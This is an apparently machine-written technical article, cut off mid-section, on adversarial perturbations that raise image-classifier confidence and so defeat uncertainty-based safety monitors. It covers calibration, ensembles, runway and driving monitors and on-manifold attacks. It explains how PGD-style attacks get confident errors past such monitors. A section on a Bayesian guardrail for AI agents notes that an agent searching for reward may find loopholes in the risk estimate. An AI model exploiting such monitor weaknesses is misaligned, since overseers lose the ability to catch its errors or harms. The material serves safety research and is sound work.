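# Adversarial inputs that raise a model's confidence on the data manifold, and what they mean for uncertainty-based safety monitors

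## Confidence, uncertainty and adversarial inputs

An image classifier outputs a label and a probability for every label it could have chosen. Engineers often use these probabilities as a safety check, with an uncertainty monitor that rejects the answer or sends the image to a person when confidence is low. *Disrupting Deep Uncertainty Estimation Without Harming Accuracy* (Galil and El-Yaniv, 2021) shows how this check can fail. EfficientNet, an image classifier, labelled a photograph of binoculars as a tank, but with low confidence, so a monitor would probably have stopped the mistake. It correctly labelled a photograph of a real tank with high confidence. Galil and El-Yaniv then changed the pixels of both photographs very slightly. Neither label changed, but the network was now more confident about the binoculars than about the tank, so no confidence threshold could accept the altered tank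 photograph and reject the altered binoculars photograph.

The attack kept every pixel close to its original value, but it did not require the result to be a picture that a camera might plausibly take. Is an uncertainty monitor safe if the attacker can only use plausible pictures, which lie on the data manifold (the set of inputs that real data could include)? If not, how much does the restriction reduce the risk?

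### Confidence and calibration

The last layer of a classifier produces one number per class, the logits $z_1,\dots,z_K$. The softmax function turns them into probabilities that add up to one:

$$p_c=\frac{e^{z_c}}{\sum_{k=1}^{K}e^{z_k}}$$

"Confidence" is the standard name for the largest softmax probability, the one assigned to the predicted label. With two classes, it depends only on the gap $g$ between the logits and equals $1/(1+e^{-g})$, so a gap of 0.4 gives a confidence of 0.60 and a gap of 5 gives 0.993. The formula doesn't make the gap small when the input is strange. In *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, Gal and Ghahramani (2015) warn that people often misread softmax output as a measure of how sure the model is, and they sketch a two-class network that classifies a point far from all its training data with probability 1.

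A classifier is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so 80% of the answers it gives at confidence 0.8 should be correct. The usual measure is expected calibration error, which is calculated by sorting predictions into bins by confidence and averaging the gap between confidence and accuracy over the bins. Good calibration doesn't imply high accuracy. For example, a classifier that always gives each class a probability of 0.5 on a balanced two-class problem is perfectly calibrated, but its output can't be used to tell the classes apart.

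*On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) found that newer networks made fewer errors than older ones but were worse calibrated. It recommended temperature scaling, which divides every logit by one constant. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) notes that engineers fit this constant to labelled data held back from training, and that accuracy stays the same (dividing by a positive constant can't change which logit is largest). Gillis and Trappenberg, in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026), report that recent networks are often better calibrated before any correction than those of 2017. They also caution that a model that is well calibrated on familiar data can still be confidently wrong when the inputs change.

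Calibration is weaker still against an attacker, because it describes average accuracy over a stream of inputs, and the attacker can choose inputs from outside that stream. Suppose a perfectly calibrated classifier gives 10,000 answers at confidence 0.99. About 100 of them are wrong, and the attacker needs only one. Temperature scaling doesn't help either. In the two-class case, it divides every gap between logits by the same constant, which doesn't change how inputs rank by confidence, so any mistake that ranked above a correct answer still does.

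### Splitting predictive entropy in two

Confidence looks only at the top class. Predictive entropy takes in the whole distribution:

$$H(p)=-\sum_{c}p_c\log p_c$$

Entropy is zero when one class has all the probability and reaches its maximum, $\log K$, when all $K$ classes are equally likely. With natural logarithms, that maximum is about 0.69 nats for two classes and 6.9 nats for a thousand.

High entropy can have two different causes. Aleatoric uncertainty is the kind that more data would not remove. *Sufficient Conditions for Idealised Models to Have No Adversarial Examples* (Gal and Smith, 2018) gives the example of a handwritten digit that could be a 1 or a 7. Epistemic uncertainty comes from having seen too little relevant data. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2019) illustrates the difference with a weather forecaster, who may be very certain that the chance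 of rain is 50% (aleatoric), or may put it at 20% with too little data to trust the estimate (epistemic). A single probability distribution can't distinguish the two, but comparing several plausible models can, because they will all split their probability between 1 and 7 for the ambiguous digit but may give different predictions for an unfamiliar one.

Suppose $M$ models give the distributions $p_1,\dots,p_M$ for the same input, with average $\bar p$. A natural measure of their disagreement is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence (a standard measure of how far one distribution lies from another) between each model and the average:

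$$I=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m}\sum_{c}p_m(c)\log\frac{p_m(c)}{\bar p(c)}$$

Now split the logarithm into $\log p_m(c)$ and $-\log\bar p(c)$. The first piece sums to minus the average entropy of the individual models. In the second piece, averaging over $m$ replaces $p_m(c)$ with $\bar p(c)$, which leaves the entropy of the average. Rearranged, this gives

$$H(\bar p)=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m}H(p_m)+I$$

The left side is the total predictive entropy. The first term on the right, the expected entropy, is the average entropy of the individual models' predictions, and researchers interpret it as aleatoric uncertainty. The second term, $I$, is the mutual information between the label and the choice of model. It measures how much information the true label is expected to give about which model is right, and researchers interpret it as epistemic uncertainty.

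Here are three sets of outputs from a three-member ensemble on a two-class problem, where each output is the probability of the first class:

| Outputs | Total entropy (nats) | Expected entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99, 0.99, 0.01 | 0.64 | 0.06 | 0.58 |
| 0.66, 0.66, 0.66 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0 |
| 0.70, 0.50, 0.30 | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.05 |

The top two rows have an average output of 0.66 and almost the same total entropy, so a monitor that uses either number treats them alike. In the top row, each member is nearly certain but one contradicts the other two, while in the middle row all three outputs indicate that the input is ambiguous. Mutual information completely separates these two cases. The bottom row shows a weakness of the measure that Gillis and Trappenberg discuss in their survey. The members favor different classes, but the mutual information stays low because each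 member is so uncertain.

The formula implies that mutual information can never exceed predictive entropy, as Smith and Gal (2018) point out in *Understanding Measures of Uncertainty for Adversarial Example Detection*. If an attacker pushes the averaged confidence of a two-class ensemble up to 0.99, predictive entropy falls to 0.06 nats, and mutual information can't be higher than that. Switching a monitor from entropy to mutual information therefore doesn't help against an attack that has already driven entropy close to zero. However, the attacker has to make every member confident in the wrong answer, because three members can average 0.99 only if each gives that answer a probability of at least 0.97.

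Some researchers use variance instead of entropy. *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* (2026) calls the entropy split the most widely used but prefers a version based on the variance of each class probability across models. Smith and Gal show that this variance is, up to a constant, the leading term in a series expansion of mutual information, so the two scores should often rise and fall together.

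The split is algebraically exact, but it is much less certain that its two terms measure what the names "aleatoric" and "epistemic" suggest. Bickford Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, argue that the terms only estimate how much uncertainty would remain after unlimited data and how much that data would remove, and that these estimates can be far off. Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, proves that the usual measure of epistemic uncertainty, mutual information, contradicts its usual definition as uncertainty that more data would reduce. In Young's example, inputs are either 0 or 1, and every training input is 0. The label at 1 equals a hidden coin flip that has no effect on the labels at 0. Mutual information about the label at 1 is therefore $\log 2$, the maximum, and more training data does not reduce it, although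 a single labelled example at 1 would reduce it to zero.

Young's result on ensembles is a bigger problem for monitors. In the case closest to an ordinary ensemble, where the members fit one fixed dataset exactly, their disagreement equals noise left over from the random starting weights, and a training setting controls the scale of that noise. In another case, the disagreement shrinks to zero while the true epistemic uncertainty stays positive. Disagreement therefore isn't a direct measure of epistemic uncertainty, though it may still be a useful warning signal.

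### Where the several models come from

*Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell, 2016) proposes the most direct method, training several networks. A deep ensemble typically has five networks of the same design, each trained on the full dataset but with different initial random weights and a different data order. At test time the ensemble averages their probabilities, and the formulas above apply unchanged. The members are meant to agree where the training data determine the answer and disagree where they don't. Gillis and Trappenberg still treat deep ensembles as the standard that less computationally demanding methods have to match. An ensemble of five needs five times as much computation as a single network, both for training and for each prediction, and adding more members helps little.

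Monte Carlo dropout obtains multiple models from a single network. Dropout is a training technique that randomly switches off some of the network's units at each step, and engineers normally turn it off after training. Gal and Ghahramani leave it on. They run the same input through the network many times, with a different random selection of units switched off each time, and average the outputs as if each pass came from a separate model. They prove that this is an approximate form of Bayesian inference. The method is popular largely because it needs no extra training. But all the passes share one set of trained weights, so they tend to resemble each other. Gillis and Trappenberg conclude that the method tends to underestimate epistemic uncertainty, particularly far from the training data, where a monitor would most need an accurate estimate.

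Bayesian neural networks are the principled version of the same idea. In place of one fixed set of weights $w$, the designer starts with a prior distribution over all possible weights, and the training data $D$ turn it into a posterior distribution $p(w\mid D)$. The prediction is an average over that posterior:

$$p(y\mid x,D)=\int p(y\mid x,w)\,p(w\mid D)\,dw$$

Each set of weights drawn from the posterior acts as one ensemble member. Nobody can compute this integral exactly for a modern network with millions of weights. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo comes closest, because its samples approach the true posterior if it runs for long enough. *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* (2021) ran it on hundreds of Google's TPU chips to get a reference answer. Practical systems instead use variational inference, which fits a much simpler distribution to the posterior. This distribution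 usually settles around one good set of weights and misses the others, so it too understates epistemic uncertainty. A theorem about exact Bayesian networks therefore doesn't automatically apply to the approximations people deploy.

### Adversarial inputs

Smith and Gal concede that the term "adversarial example" has no precise definition. It most commonly means an input that is very close to a real data point but that the network misclassifies with high confidence. Gal and Smith use a wider definition that also includes meaningless images, far from any training data, that the network labels with high confidence.

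An altered input $x+\delta$ counts as "very close" to the original $x$ if the size of the perturbation $\delta$ is at most a limit $\epsilon$. The max norm (or $L_\infty$ norm) measures size by the largest change to any single pixel value. The Euclidean norm, $L_2$, measures the combined change, so a few pixels can change a lot if the rest stay the same. The largest limit Galil and El-Yaniv set for an attacker with full knowledge of the network was 0.005 in the max norm, with pixel values between 0 and 1, which is a little over one step on the 0 to 255 scale.

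Changes this small can work because an image has so many pixel values. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 of them. If the gap between two logits responds roughly linearly to each value, with an average slope of 0.01 in magnitude, then moving every value by 0.005 in the direction that widens the gap adds about 7.5 to it. That is enough to raise a two-class confidence from 0.60 to above 0.999. The effects of a random perturbation of the same size would mostly cancel out.

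The gradient gives the right direction for every pixel at once. The fast gradient sign method takes one step of size $\epsilon$ along the sign of the gradient of some objective $L$, such as the network's loss on the correct label. Projected gradient descent, or PGD, repeats this with smaller steps of size $\alpha$:

$$x_{t+1}=\Pi_\epsilon\big(x_t+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(x_t))\big)$$

If a pixel has moved more than $\epsilon$ from its original value, the projection $\Pi_\epsilon$ moves it back to the limit. An attacker can also use this procedure to raise the model's confidence, by setting $L$ to the probability of the predicted class or to the negative predictive entropy.

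Computing the gradient requires white-box access, meaning full knowledge of the network and its weights. With black-box access, the attacker can only send inputs and see the outputs. Attacks can still work in this setting, because perturbations that fool one network often fool others. For their black-box attacks on single networks, Galil and El-Yaniv computed gradients on a stand-in ensemble of ten networks and queried the target only for its predicted labels.

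Even an attack designed only to change the label often raises the model's confidence. Smith and Gal explain that probabilities sum to one, so pushing up a wrong class until it dominates also lowers entropy. *Calibrating Uncertainty for Zero-Shot Adversarial CLIP* (2025) measured this effect on CLIP, a model that matches images with text. A PGD attack with 100 steps and a perturbation limit of 1/255 lowered both accuracy and entropy on most of the 16 datasets. A monitor that flags high entropy would have ranked many of these errors as less suspicious than ordinary images.

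Adversarial training is the standard defence against attacks that aim to change the predicted label. Each training step runs an attack such as PGD on the current examples, then adjusts the weights so that the network classifies the altered versions correctly. This helps considerably, but it lowers accuracy on unaltered inputs and protects only partially. *Robustness Meets Uncertainty* (2026) reports a benchmark on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small images in ten classes, in which a network with standard adversarial training classified 85.1% of unaltered images correctly and 54.4% under a 100-step PGD attack.

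## How safety monitors use uncertainty

An uncertainty monitor compares a confidence score $\kappa(x)$ for the input $x$ with a threshold $\theta$. The monitor accepts the model's answer if $\kappa(x)>\theta$ and rejects it otherwise. After a rejection, the system may give no answer, switch to a simpler and safer procedure, or pass the input to a person. A score that rises with uncertainty, such as entropy, can be negated to fit the same rule.

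### Coverage and selective risk

Let $g(x)$ be 1 if the monitor accepts and 0 if it rejects, and let $\ell$ be 1 if the model's answer is wrong and 0 if it is right. For inputs $x$ with true labels $y$ drawn from a distribution $P$, coverage $\phi$ and selective risk $R$ are

$$\phi=\mathbb{E}_P[g(x)],\qquad R=\frac{\mathbb{E}_P[\ell(f(x),y)\,g(x)]}{\phi}$$

Coverage is the share of inputs that the monitor accepts, and selective risk is the error rate among them. A stricter threshold lowers coverage and, if the uncertainty score helps predict errors, also lowers selective risk. The risk-coverage curve plots selective risk against coverage for every possible threshold.

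Galil and El-Yaniv plot this curve for ResNet-18, a fairly small image classifier, on CIFAR-10. With no rejection, the network misclassifies about 5% of the test images, or roughly 500 of 10,000. If the monitor accepts only the 80% of images with the highest confidence, selective risk falls to about 0.5%, or about 40 errors among 8,000 accepted answers. The 2,000 rejected images include the other 460 errors and about 1,540 correct answers. The monitor removes more than nine-tenths of the errors, but about three in four of its rejections are unnecessary.

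The curve depends only on how the score ranks inputs. A badly calibrated network can therefore support a good monitor, as long as its mistakes mostly rank below its correct answers. For the same reason, an attacker can ruin the monitor just by changing the ranking.

### Confidence, disagreement and typicality

Researchers use three kinds of score to decide which inputs a monitor should reject, and they often treat the scores as interchangeable. For example, if a classifier is trained only to tell cats from dogs, its monitor should reject both a blurred photograph that could show either animal and a sharp photograph of an aeroplane, but for different reasons.

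A confidence monitor on a classifier of cats and dogs rejects a blurred photograph because the network splits its probability between the two labels, but it may accept a photograph of an aeroplane. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, point out that an aeroplane can have the features that separate cats from dogs, and the classifier will then label it confidently. Confidence reflects doubt about which known label fits, so it can be high even when the input is unlike the training data. They tested 14 networks trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in a thousand classes, against out-of-distribution images, which come from a different source than the training data. With the threshold set to accept 95% of ordinary images, scores computed from the logits, including confidence and entropy, also accepted more than 60% of the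 out-of-distribution images on average. The opposite mistake is also common, because ordinary ImageNet photographs that contain several objects have more than one correct label and so get high uncertainty.

A monitor based on epistemic uncertainty rejects an input when several plausible models disagree about it by more than a set threshold. It accepts the blurred photograph if every model gives each label a probability of one half, even though the answer is then as likely to be wrong as right. It rejects the aeroplane only if the models disagree enough about it. Li and colleagues argue that this becomes less likely as training data accumulate, because the posterior over weights narrows and the plausible models converge. Their disagreement then disappears, even though the monitor can still encounter out-of-distribution inputs such as the aeroplane. They demonstrated the effect with a Bayesian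 final layer on top of a fixed network. As the training set grew, this model became worse at detecting out-of-distribution images, and its performance approached that of a single ordinary model.

That argument assumes that enough training data would determine the whole model, but in Young's coin-flip example no amount of data does. Whether disagreement persists on unfamiliar inputs therefore depends on how strongly the model's design ties its behaviour on them to its behaviour on familiar inputs.

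The third kind of monitor ignores the label and scores how typical the input is. One version trains a generative model to estimate the input's probability density. Another measures how far the network's internal features for the input lie from those of the training data, often with the Mahalanobis distance, which allows for features that vary more in some directions than in others. Such a monitor can reject the aeroplane only if its representation separates aeroplanes from pets. It may not, because a classifier learns only the features that help with its own task. Li and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. The Mahalanobis score ranked a random dog as more unusual than a random training-class image with probability 0.537, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

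Density monitors have a different problem. Suppose that ordinary data in one dimension follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and that foreign data follow one with mean 2 and the same variance. The points $-1$ and $1$ have the same density under the ordinary distribution, so a density monitor treats them alike. But $1$ is equally likely under both distributions, while $-1$ is about 55 times as likely under the ordinary one. Even an exact estimate of the ordinary density cannot reveal this, because the difference also depends on where the foreign data lie, which an adversary can choose.

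### Unusual inputs and wrong answers

A more basic objection to typicality monitors is that they test for the wrong property. In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) define a model's scope as the inputs on which it is correct, and argue that a safety monitor should reject everything outside that scope. Unusual inputs are often within it. When they doubled the brightness of CIFAR-10 images, a ResNet-34's accuracy fell from about 94% to 80%, so a monitor that rejected every brightened image would discard four correct answers for each mistake it caught.

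*Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios* (Lin, Dutta and colleagues, 2025) reports the same result in a control task. A small neural network balanced a pole on a moving cart while the researchers varied gravity and the pole's length and mass. In many settings, the pole stayed up even though the motion became very improbable given the training data.

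The converse case, in which the model gets an ordinary-looking input wrong, is the dangerous one. To measure it, Guérin and colleagues simulated a perfect out-of-distribution detector. They built 27 datasets by mixing ordinary test images with images of new classes, corrupted images or adversarially altered ones, and used each image's known origin as the detector's output. Even with new classes, where the model's answer on every unusual image is wrong, the perfect detector missed more than 7% of the model's errors in most cases. It missed a larger share with corrupted and adversarially altered images.

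The simulated detector is set up to reject every attacked image, so the only errors it misses are ordinary mistakes on unaltered test images. The experiment shows that errors would remain even if every attack were detected, but it doesn't measure how many attacks a real detector would catch.

### Monitors for aircraft and cars

*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) combines several monitors for a model that finds the runway in an image taken during landing. The model was a small version of YOLOv5, a standard network for locating objects, trained on synthetic images of 22 runways. The test set had 2,212 images of 79 other runways.

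One monitor checked whether the aircraft's position and attitude were within the limits for a normal approach. A second compared four properties of the image, such as brightness and saturation, with their usual range in the training set. A third checked whether values from the network's last layer before the output fell inside boxes drawn around the values for correct training detections. None of the three monitors directly applies a threshold to an uncertainty score, but Dario and colleagues put the third in the same category as confidence thresholds, ensembles and Monte Carlo dropout, because all of these check the model's own computations for signs of error.

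Dario and colleagues measured the first three columns of numbers in this table, which are percentages of all images. Coverage and selective risk are calculated from those columns.

| Monitor | Errors caught | Errors missed | Correct answers rejected | Coverage | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 20.2 | 0 | 100 | 20.2 |
| Flight position | 4.6 | 15.6 | 15.9 | 79.5 | 19.6 |
| Image properties | 4.1 | 16.1 | 15.0 | 80.9 | 19.9 |
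| Network's internal values | 4.0 | 16.2 | 6.6 | 89.4 | 18.1 |
| All three | 9.7 | 10.5 | 31.1 | 59.2 | 17.7 |

Together the three monitors caught nearly half of the errors, but they rejected 41% of the images to do it, and 17.7% of the answers they accepted were still wrong. They reduced missed errors from 20.2% of all images to 10.5%, while rejecting the same number of images at random would have reduced them to about 12%. A count of caught errors therefore means little without the coverage, which is the share of images accepted. The monitors were deliberately simple, so these results don't show what a better design could do.

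*Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (Salvi, Trapp and Weiss, 2025) compares monitors that predict, from weather, scene and image quality, when a detector will miss a car in footage from real roads. A random monitor, included for comparison, caught errors on 20.2% of images and wrongly rejected 23.6%. A decision tree trained for the task did hardly better, catching errors on 19.3% and wrongly rejecting 20.6%. The paper's own monitor wrongly rejected only 1.4% of images, but caught errors on just 1.8%.

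In the landing study, severe corruption changed which monitor was useful. Under the strongest random noise, the detector failed on 81.6% of images. The monitor of image properties rejected all of these, while the monitor of internal values caught errors on only 4.7% of images and missed them on 76.9%. Noise that disrupts a network also disrupts the internal values that such a monitor uses.

Lin and colleagues built a monitor that uses uncertainty more directly and predicts collisions instead of classifying images. A neural network predicts the next five positions of a simulated race car from the last five. The monitor takes the car's smallest predicted distance from the walls, subtracts the required 0.3 metres and a safety margin, and raises an alarm if the result is negative. The margin comes from adaptive conformal prediction, a method that tracks how much past predictions overestimated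 this distance and widens the margin when it has been too small more than 10% of the time. Ordinary conformal prediction fixes the margin in advance from a calibration set, and its guarantee requires new data to be exchangeable with that set, which roughly means that the order of the examples carries no information. Driving data that drift over time violate this condition.

They then disabled 5 of the 21 laser beams that the car steers by. Without a margin, the monitor warned of 48% of the violations. The margin raised this to 56%, and retraining the predictor on its own large errors raised it to 94%, while the share of alarms that were correct fell from 100% to 76%. When they added noise to the beams instead, the margin alone raised the share of violations caught from 79% to 96%, but only 61% of the alarms were correct. The uncertainty estimate therefore helped much more with noisy beams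 than with disabled ones, where most of the improvement came from retraining the predictor.

### A Bayesian guardrail for AI agents

The same rule could apply to an AI agent's actions, with an estimated probability of harm as the score. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, propose a guardrail that keeps a posterior distribution over theories $\tau$ of how the world works, given data $D$. For a proposed action in a given situation, together written $x$, it looks for a theory that is both plausible and pessimistic:

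$$\tilde\tau=\arg\max_\tau\;P(\tau\mid D)\,P(\text{harm}\mid x,\tau,D)$$

The guardrail rejects the action if $\tilde\tau$ puts the probability of harm above a limit $C$. Averaging over theories would be less cautious. Suppose 20 theories are equally plausible, and 19 predict no harm while one predicts certain harm. The average probability of harm is 5%, so a limit of 10% would allow the action, even though harm is certain if that last theory is true. The guardrail instead uses that theory's probability of 100% and rejects the action.

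Bengio and colleagues prove that, with enough independent data from a fixed source, the harm probability under $\tilde\tau$ is at least as high as the true one, though they do not say how much data is enough. An agent's own choices affect what data it sees, so they also prove a version without the independence assumption. This version uses the highest harm estimate from a set of theories. A theory is included if its posterior weight is at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the combined weight of itself and all the more plausible theories. If $\alpha$ is smaller than $\delta$ times the prior weight of the true theory, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ the estimate is never below the true harm probability.

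In their experiment, an agent chose among ten levers with noisy rewards, and the machine exploded if a reward exceeded a limit, so the levers with the highest rewards were also the most dangerous. There were 1,024 theories with equal prior weight, so meeting that condition for a 95% guarantee requires $\alpha$ below 0.00005. When $\alpha$ was close to zero, the guardrail rejected almost every action, so the machine rarely exploded but the agent earned little. When $\alpha$ was close to 1, the guardrail rarely rejected an action, and the machine often exploded.

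The proofs also assume that the true theory is among those considered and has nonzero prior weight, that someone has specified what counts as harm, and that the guardrail can compute the posterior. The last assumption matters most here, because Bengio and colleagues expect a neural network to estimate the posterior. They list adversarial attacks on that network as an open problem, and ask how to ensure that the agent hasn't learned to find loopholes in the risk estimate. Even an agent that isn't malicious will tend to find actions whose risk the guardrail underestimates if it searches for the most rewarding action that the guardrail will accept.

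### Accidents and adversaries

A monitor can fail by accident, when the model happens to be confidently wrong about an input, or because someone searched for such an input. Galil and El-Yaniv give the example of a lender that approves only the applications its model is most confident about. An attacker who wants to bankrupt the lender raises the model's confidence in applicants who will default. No predicted label changes, so the lender can't detect the attack by tracking the model's accuracy.

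Validation on random test data measures the risk of accidents. If 8,000 accepted test images contain no errors, the selective risk is below about 0.04% with 95% confidence, provided future inputs come from the same source. This calculation works because selective risk is an average over $P$, and a random sample estimates an average well.

An attacker can replace $x$ with any input $x'$ from some set $A(x)$, such as all images within a small perturbation limit that keep the true label $y$. The share of inputs on which the attacker can get a wrong answer past the monitor is

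$$R_{\text{adv}}=\mathbb{E}_P\Big[\max_{x'\in A(x)}\ell(f(x'),y)\,g(x')\Big]$$

Taking the maximum over $A(x)$ makes rare inputs matter. Suppose that one in every billion inputs from the source is a confident mistake, and that every $A(x)$ contains at least one. A random test set of 10,000 images then has about a 1 in 100,000 chance of including such a mistake, so the monitor will almost certainly look flawless. An attacker who can search $A(x)$ well enough to find the mistake succeeds every time. Testing on random noise or fog can also miss these mistakes, because it still averages over a sample, with a few more points drawn from a different distribution.

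Adaptive conformal prediction's guarantee holds even if an adversary picks the data, but it limits only how often the margin is too small over a long run. With the settings that Lin and colleagues used, the bound for a run of 200 steps is about 20% of the steps, and an attacker could concentrate those failures just before a collision. The method also relies on accurate measurements of the car's position, which an attacker might falsify.

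Restricting the attacker to the data manifold removes inputs from $A(x)$, so $R_{\text{adv}}$ either falls or stays the same. How far it falls depends on whether the remaining inputs include confident mistakes, which may exist even when selective risk on test data is low.

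## What it means for an input to stay on the data manifold

An image of a capital A in one typeface, drawn on a grid of 28 by 28 pixels, has 784 pixel values, so it is a point in a space of 784 dimensions. Rotating, shearing, enlarging or shifting the letter changes the pixels in complicated ways, but six numbers determine the whole image: one for rotation, one for scale, two for shear and two for position. As these numbers vary, the image moves over a curved six-dimensional surface, called a manifold. Almost every other point in the space looks like static. Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018), in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, built a dataset called FONTS in this way, from the letters A to J in 1,000 typefaces.

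The manifold hypothesis extends the idea to real data by assuming that high-dimensional data lie "on or near a low-dimensional manifold" (Kiani, Wang and Weber, *Hardness of Learning Neural Networks under the Manifold Hypothesis*, 2024). Nobody can write down the manifold of photographs, so the evidence is indirect. *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning* (2021) calls the hypothesis controversial for images, but notes in its favour that random pixels hardly ever form a meaningful picture. *Dimension-independent rates for structured neural density estimation* (2024) reports that the 2021 paper put the dimension of ImageNet between 25 and 40, thousands of times smaller than the number of pixel values in a typical image.

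A single smooth surface is probably too simple a model of the data manifold. *Verifying the Union of Manifolds Hypothesis for Image Data* (Brown, 2022) found that common image datasets are better described as a set of disconnected pieces that differ in dimension.

The words "or near" are needed because a perfectly thin surface has no volume, and camera noise alone would push nearly every photograph off it. In practice, "on the manifold" has to mean within some small distance that someone has to choose.

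### Closeness, density, frequency and appearance

Researchers often replace "on the manifold" with a condition that is easier to check, such as requiring the perturbation to be small. In EMNIST, a dataset of handwritten characters, some background pixels have the same value in every image. Stutz and colleagues point out that changing one of those pixels, however slightly, produces an image with zero probability under the data distribution. Rotating a letter by 20 degrees turns many pixels from black to white, but the image stays on the manifold. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, replaced the goldfinch in a photograph with a pineapple, then added random noise to the original with the same Euclidean norm as that change. The noisy picture still shows a goldfinch, so the norm can't be used to distinguish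 a new object from noise.

Being on the manifold is also different from having high density. A standard normal distribution in 784 dimensions has its highest density at the origin, about $e^{392}$ times the density at a typical sample, yet nearly all samples lie about 28 units from the origin. Something similar happens with diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step. In *Diffusion Models as Cartoonists*, Karczewski, Heinonen and Garg (2024) searched for the images to which such models assign the highest density. They found blank images, cartoon-like drawings and blurry pictures, although the training data contained no cartoons. *Generating High Fidelity Data from Low-density Regions using Diffusion Models* (2022) reports that another kind of density model assigned very high likelihoods to sketches, which its training data barely covered. Conversely, a letter in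 a rare typeface can have low density and still be on the manifold.

The training distribution describes how often different inputs occur, which a single image can't reveal. FONTS, for example, draws its rotations evenly between −90 and 90 degrees. An attacker who sends only letters rotated by 89 degrees stays on the manifold, but random sampling would almost never produce such a stream. An upside-down letter is outside the distribution but lies on the larger manifold of letters at any angle, so any claim about the data manifold has to specify which data it refers to. Tramèr and colleagues make a related point about real datasets, which are usually a cleaned and standardised subset of natural inputs.

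An image can also look natural without being on the manifold. For example, nobody would notice a slightly altered background pixel. *Effect of Ambient-Intrinsic Dimension Gap on Adversarial Vulnerability* (Haldar, Xing and Song, 2024) distinguishes on-manifold attacks, which a person can perceive, from off-manifold attacks, which a person cannot. Real photographs can also look fake. In *SCOOTER* (Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues, 2025), people rated images from −2 (definitely modified) to +2 (definitely real), and unaltered ImageNet photographs averaged only 0.59 to 1.03 across six experiments.

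### The true label must not change

Stutz and colleagues start from an input $x$ with label $y$, a classifier $f$ and the true data distribution $p$. A perturbed version $\tilde x$ is an on-manifold adversarial example if

$$f(\tilde x)\neq y\qquad\text{and}\qquad p(y\mid\tilde x)>p(y'\mid\tilde x)\ \text{ for every other label } y'$$

The first condition means that the classifier no longer gives the original label, and the second means that this label is still the most probable one for the new image. The second condition involves the data manifold because label probabilities make sense only for inputs that the data distribution could produce.

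A handwritten 5 shows why the second condition is necessary. If we gradually extend its lower curve until it closes into a loop, every image along the way could be someone's handwriting, so the path never leaves the manifold. But at some point most people who wrote that shape would have meant a 6. A classifier that switches to 6 there is right, but an evaluation that keeps the original label of 5 will record the switch as a successful attack.

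The same mistake can lead to wrong theoretical conclusions. In an example from Stutz and colleagues, every input of one class equals 0 and every input of the other equals $\epsilon$. An attacker who can move inputs by $\epsilon$ can turn a 0 into an $\epsilon$, and any accurate classifier will then change its answer. The new input is not an adversarial example, because the original label has probability 0 at that point. Counting it as one would wrongly suggest that no accurate classifier is robust.

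The definition is still too broad for an uncertainty monitor because it allows near-ties. Suppose an image is a 5 with probability 0.51 and a 6 with probability 0.49, and the classifier answers 6 with confidence 0.5. Both conditions hold, but the monitor can reject the answer. The attack defeats the monitor only if the confidence also exceeds the threshold $\theta$.

A small perturbation limit doesn't guarantee the second condition. Tramèr and colleagues altered handwritten digits to look more like similar images of other digits, and changing only 20 pixels turned one 3 into a 5. They asked people to label the results and counted a success if more than 70% agreed on a new digit. When each pixel could change by at most 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1, an automated version of this method succeeded on 37% of images and a manual version on 88%. One network was mathematically guaranteed to keep the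 correct original label for 87% of test images under any change within that limit. On the manually altered images, it agreed with people only 12% of the time, because it kept giving the old label.

A better measure of distance won't easily solve this. Tramèr and colleagues prove that if a distance always placed images with the same label closer together than images with different labels, a classifier could solve the task perfectly by copying the label of the nearest known example. Finding such a distance is therefore as hard as the original task.

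### Searching with a known generator

Keeping an input on the manifold is easiest when researchers made the data themselves. The program that draws the FONTS letters is an exact map from a latent code (the letter, typeface and transformation values) to an image. An attack can keep the letter fixed and change the transformation, so every image it tries is on the manifold. Even then, the label may no longer fit the image, because an H rotated by 90 degrees can look like an I with serifs.

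*In-distribution adversarial attacks on object recognition models using gradient-free search* (2021) uses computer-rendered objects. Its method starts from a correctly classified image and tries nearby camera and lighting settings until the classifier makes a mistake. Because the researchers chose the range of settings for the training images, they know whether the new image's settings are within that range. But rendered scenes vary in fewer ways than photographs do, so the results may not hold for photographs.

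*Dual Manifold Adversarial Robustness* (2020) uses images closer to photographs. It trains StyleGAN, an image generator, on ten broad classes from ImageNet, then builds a new dataset from the generated images. This dataset's manifold is known exactly, but it is the manifold of StyleGAN's output rather than of real photographs.

### Learning the manifold from data

For real data, the usual substitute is a pair of neural networks. An encoder turns an image $x$ into a short latent code $z=\mathrm{enc}(x)$, and a decoder turns codes back into images. The attack of Stutz and colleagues leaves the pixels alone and searches for a change $\zeta$ to the code:

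$$\max_{\zeta}\;L\big(f(\mathrm{dec}(z+\zeta)),\,y\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad\|\zeta\|_\infty\le\eta$$

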